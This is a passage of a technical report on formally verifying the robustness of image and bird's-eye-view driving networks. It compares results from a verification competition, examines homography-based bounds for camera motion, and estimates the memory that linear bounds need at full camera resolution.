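| MetaRoom | recognize an object from a moving camera | 5,376 | 100 | 94 | 5 |
| VGG16 | classify a photograph | up to 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
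| Collins Aerospace | not described | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The YOLO benchmark is the closest in kind to a driving detector. YOLO is a family of networks that find objects in a single pass over an image. The benchmark network is YOLO's second version with a much smaller backbone, trained on adversarial images. It takes a 52 × 52 pixel image and divides it into 13 × 13 cells. For each cell it predicts five boxes, each with a position, a confidence score and class scores, for a total of 845 boxes and 21,125 output numbers.

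Because the network has so many outputs, the designers had to define a correct answer. Their property holds if, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. A network can satisfy this property and still detect objects that are not there, which can make a car brake sharply. The property also applies to the raw output, before the usual step that removes duplicate boxes. A BEV detector would need a stricter property, which would be harder to prove.

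The CCTSDB benchmark, named after a Chinese dataset of traffic signs, uses a network with about 100,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each settled all 39 of its problems. The organizers had no description of the benchmark when they published the 2025 results, so the meaning of its two inputs is unclear. With only two inputs, a verifier can split the input range into small pieces, as it does for the five inputs of the competition's cGAN benchmark.

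The Collins Aerospace network has the largest input of any benchmark in the competition, but that input is only about a twentieth the size of six full-sized camera images. Both tools that entered found counterexamples for all six problems, so neither proved a property. Finding a counterexample only requires running the network and computing its gradients, which is practical at this size. Of these benchmarks, VGG16 has the largest input for which any tool proved a property, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change.

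### Which scores are proofs

α,β-CROWN did not have the highest YOLO score. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, claimed 71 of the 72 problems. However, NNV can use two kinds of method, and only one of them gives a proof. The first computes sets that are guaranteed to contain every possible output. The second, conformal prediction, runs the network on sample inputs and derives a range that will contain the output for another such input with a chosen probability. A rare harmful input can lie outside that range.

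Kaulen and colleagues describe both methods but do not say which one produced each score. On another benchmark, the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, NNV reported verifying 190 of 200 problems, but other tools found counterexamples to 19 of those results. α,β-CROWN proved only 100. A sound method makes such errors only if its program has a bug, so NNV probably used the probabilistic method there and may have done the same for YOLO. The safer figure for YOLO is therefore α,β-CROWN's 61, or 85% of the problems. NeuralSAT and PyRAT reported 52 and 40. No tool found a counterexample on YOLO, so the remaining 11 problems may also be provable.

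Rounding also affects the scores. In 2025, the organizers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, they required each counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If a counterexample's output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the organizers no longer use it to penalize another tool's proof.

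### Camera motion as a box of pixel ranges

MetaRoom is the only one of these benchmarks that perturbs the input by moving the camera. It uses a dense point cloud scanned from a room to compute the image a camera would take from any position. The networks classify 20 kinds of object in 32 × 56 pixel images. They have four or six convolutional layers and up to 7.4 million parameters.

In each problem, the camera either moves along one axis or turns about another. The designers computed the lowest and highest values each pixel takes during the movement and passed these ranges to the verifier. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each proved 94 of the 100 problems and found counterexamples for five.

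The movements are very small. The examples in the benchmark's description are a shift of 0.00001 m, less than the width of a human hair, and a turn of 0.00025°. On the cameras that BEVFormer uses, that turn would move the picture by less than a hundredth of a pixel. A camera knocked out of position by 1° turns 4,000 times as far.

The ranges partly explain why the movements have to be so small. A movement along one axis varies only in distance, but the verifier receives 5,376 separate ranges. Together they allow images in which one pixel shows the view from one end of the movement and its neighbour shows the view from the other end. No camera could take such an image, so some of the five counterexamples may be impossible in practice.

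### Camera motion through homographies

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* keeps the camera's movement as a variable. A homography is the rule that turns a camera's picture of a flat surface into the picture that the same camera would take from another position. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel at a distance u from the middle column of the new picture shows what the old picture had at distance

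f · tan(ψ + arctan(u/f)),

where f is the focal length measured in pixels. For a camera 1,600 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, f is 800. A turn of 1° then moves the picture by 14 columns in the middle and by 28 at the edge. The pixel's row also changes, except along the middle row.

The verifier has to bound the brightness of every pixel as ψ varies. As the angle grows, the point that a pixel shows travels across the old picture, so the brightness follows an irregular curve. The method bounds this curve in three steps:

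1. It splits the range of ψ in two and samples the curve in each half.
2. It fits a straight line below the samples and another above them in each half. These lines may still cross the curve between samples.
3. It finds the largest possible crossing and shifts the lines by that amount, which makes them sound.

The third step needs the curve's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the curve can change. Suppose a quantity is 0.4 at 0° and 0.5 at 1°, and can change by at most 0.3 per degree. Between the two samples it can't exceed (0.4 + 0.5)/2 + 0.3/2 = 0.6. If this upper bound is too far above the largest sampled value, the method splits the interval again. The bound can be unsound if the Lipschitz constant is too small. In April 2026, the developers corrected their program by adding a missing term to the constant.

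The lines then go to a modified version of VENUS, a verifier that checks the network exactly by solving a mixed-integer program. Because the lines are functions of ψ, VENUS can use the fact that all pixels move together. The table shows the share of 100 test images that VENUS certified for the competition's own networks. Each movement has one parameter, and the last dataset contains German traffic signs.

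| Movement | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The networks do best under roll and sideways movement. Under the experiment's assumptions, roll rotates the image and sideways movement shears it, and networks are often trained on similar changes. For yaw on MNIST, the certified share falls from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°.

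The traffic-sign network is one of the three in the competition's recognition benchmark. VENUS ran out of time on 178 of the 600 checks on this network and certified none of the others. Moving the picture leaves black borders, and filling them with a mirrored continuation of the scene made no difference. The developers attribute the result to the network's known brittleness. But VENUS is exact only for the set that the lines enclose, which still contains pictures that no camera position produces, so an uncertified image may be robust to the actual movement.

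The developers also trained a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, which would help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. They shrank the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels to suit current verifiers and did not train the network for robustness. It classifies about 91% of its test images correctly. The verifier certified 16% of the correctly classified images for shifts of up to 10 cm and 1% for turns of up to 1°. At a distance of 1 km, a 10 cm shift changes the direction to the runway by less than 0.006°. Unless the developers assumed a camera much closer to the ground, the 16% figure suggests that the network is extremely fragile or the bounds are very loose.

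The method assumes a flat scene in which no object hides another, which fits traffic signs and road markings but not a street full of cars. If the camera only rotates, however, the formula holds for any scene, because turning a camera about its own centre does not change which objects hide others. The method could therefore describe the images from a driving camera that has been knocked to a new angle, except for the strip of scene that newly enters the view. It also suits parking displays that assume flat ground, since they compute their top-down view with a homography.

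Computing the lines for a 5° flat rotation of one CIFAR-10 image took 99 seconds on a laptop. At that rate per input value, six full-sized camera images for a driving network would take almost ten days. The work can run in parallel, but the rotation also moves each pixel in a larger picture across more of its neighbours, which makes the curves harder to enclose.

### The memory that linear bounds need

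Six full-sized camera images contain 25.9 million input values, 8,438 times as many as the 3,072 in the competition's vision transformer benchmark. A linear bound has one coefficient for each input. The table shows the memory needed to store these coefficients as 32-bit numbers, with one bound for each of 40,000 map cells.

| Input | Values that may change | One bound | 40,000 bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
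| Competition's vision transformers | 3,072 | 12 kB | 0.5 GB |
| Competition's YOLO | 8,112 | 32 kB | 1.3 GB |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 811,008 | 3.2 MB | 130 GB |
| BEVFormer | 25.9 million | 104 MB | 4.1 TB |
| Position and rotation of six cameras | 36 | 144 bytes | 5.8 MB |

The largest graphics card available in the competition has 24 GB of memory, which could hold about 230 of BEVFormer's bounds if it held nothing else. Lift-Splat-Shoot's final bounds need 130 GB, which would fit in the 256 GB of main memory on one of the competition's processor-only machines. Storing the final bounds is therefore a much smaller obstacle for Lift-Splat-Shoot, the older network, than for BEVFormer.

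Besides the final bounds, a verifier needs a lower and an upper bound on every value that enters a nonlinear operation, and these are the larger part of the problem. In BEVFormer, the first layer normalization after the image lookup takes in 40,000 tokens of 256 entries each, which requires 20.5 million bounds. Their coefficients would take up about 2,100 TB.

A verifier can avoid storing all of these at once by computing a few hundred bounds at a time, reducing each to a single number, and discarding the coefficients. This loses no precision but takes time. If one backward pass takes as long as one ordinary run of BEVFormer's backbone, 0.39 seconds on a V100 card, the bounds for that single normalization step would take about three months, and the 40,000 final bounds a little over four hours. Some coefficients are always zero because a map cell initially reads from only one or two cameras,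 but this saves at most a factor of six.

Other methods avoid the coefficients by giving up information:

- Interval arithmetic stores only two numbers per value, but the radii it certified for the language transformers of 2020 were too small to be useful.
- A verifier can use intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds only for the final pass. It then needs no coefficients for the inner bounds, but it builds every relaxation from loose ranges. This works best on networks trained to have tight intervals.
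- A zonotope can keep only its largest noise variables and merge the rest. With 25.9 million pixels that may all change by the same amount, keeping 1,000 variables would preserve 0.004% of them, so the result would be close to interval arithmetic.
- One linear bound on the sum of all 40,000 margins needs only 104 MB. A positive result proves that the average margin is positive, which still allows a pedestrian's cell to be wrong.

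Randomized smoothing and networks with a small Lipschitz constant also avoid the coefficients, but randomized smoothing gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and a small Lipschitz constant requires redesigning the network.

### Perturbations with few parameters

The memory problem comes from letting every pixel change independently. Suppose instead that the lighting changes and adds the same amount b, between −ε and ε, to every pixel. A linear bound a·x + c then depends only on b, and its smallest value is

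a·x₀ + c − ε|a₁ + a₂ + …|.

For independent changes, the last term is ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). With the coefficients 3 and −2, the penalty is ε for the brightness change and 5ε for independent changes. The difference could be far greater in a network with millions of inputs, because positive and negative coefficients would probably largely cancel under a brightness change.

A verifier can also carry the bounds forward through the network as functions of b. Each value then needs a lower and an upper line, or four numbers, regardless of image size. Forward bounds are looser than backward ones, but the verifier can make up for this by splitting the range of b into slices. If each slice took as long as four runs of BEVFormer, 1,000 slices would take about 36 minutes. Nobody appears to have tested whether 1,000 slices would be enough.

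Camera pose is a harder case because pixel values are not linear in the angles. The verifier first needs bounds like those from the homography method, which help only if they remain functions of the pose. MetaRoom converts the pose into separate pixel ranges, which brings back thousands of independent inputs. The number of parameters also has to stay small. Six cameras with three shifts and three angles each have 36 parameters, and halving every range once gives 69 billion boxes.

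Until 2025, competition problems were written in a language that could not express nonlinear operations, so the designers of a power-grid benchmark had to build sines and cosines into the network. The version of the language that Ladner and colleagues introduced in 2026 supports nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks. A problem statement could therefore probably include the projection from camera pose to image position, though verifiers would still have to bound it.

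### What counterexamples rule out

No verifier can certify an image at a radius where an attack succeeds, which leaves little to certify in the competition's traffic-sign benchmark. The benchmark uses three networks with weights of +1 or −1, three images for each network, and five radii from 1 to 15, presumably in steps of 8-bit brightness. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 problems. Each radius accounts for nine problems, so at least seven of the nine images fail at the smallest radius, and even a perfect verifier could certify at most two. The networks classify between 82% and 96% of test signs correctly, so perhaps one of the nine images was misclassified before any perturbation.

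Some published tests suggest similar limits for BEV detectors, although they involve camera errors and not pixel noise. BEVDepth lost most of its accuracy on vehicles under the random camera tilts in *BEVHeight++*. The worst tilt in that range must be at least as harmful as a random one, so a certificate covering the whole range could guarantee very little accuracy. Adversarial patches can also mislead deformable attention, which BEVFormer uses. None of these tests gives a pixel radius at which a BEV detector fails, so they do not show how much a verifier could certify at 1/255.

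Different training can raise these limits. Ladner and colleagues report verification rates for convolutional networks trained to be certifiable, allowing up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image and counting misclassified images as failures.

| Dataset and radius | Correct on clean images | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

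The networks for the larger radius lose about 26 percentage points of clean accuracy on the same images. Even with this training, α,β-CROWN timed out on up to 14% of the images, which have at most 64 × 64 pixels.
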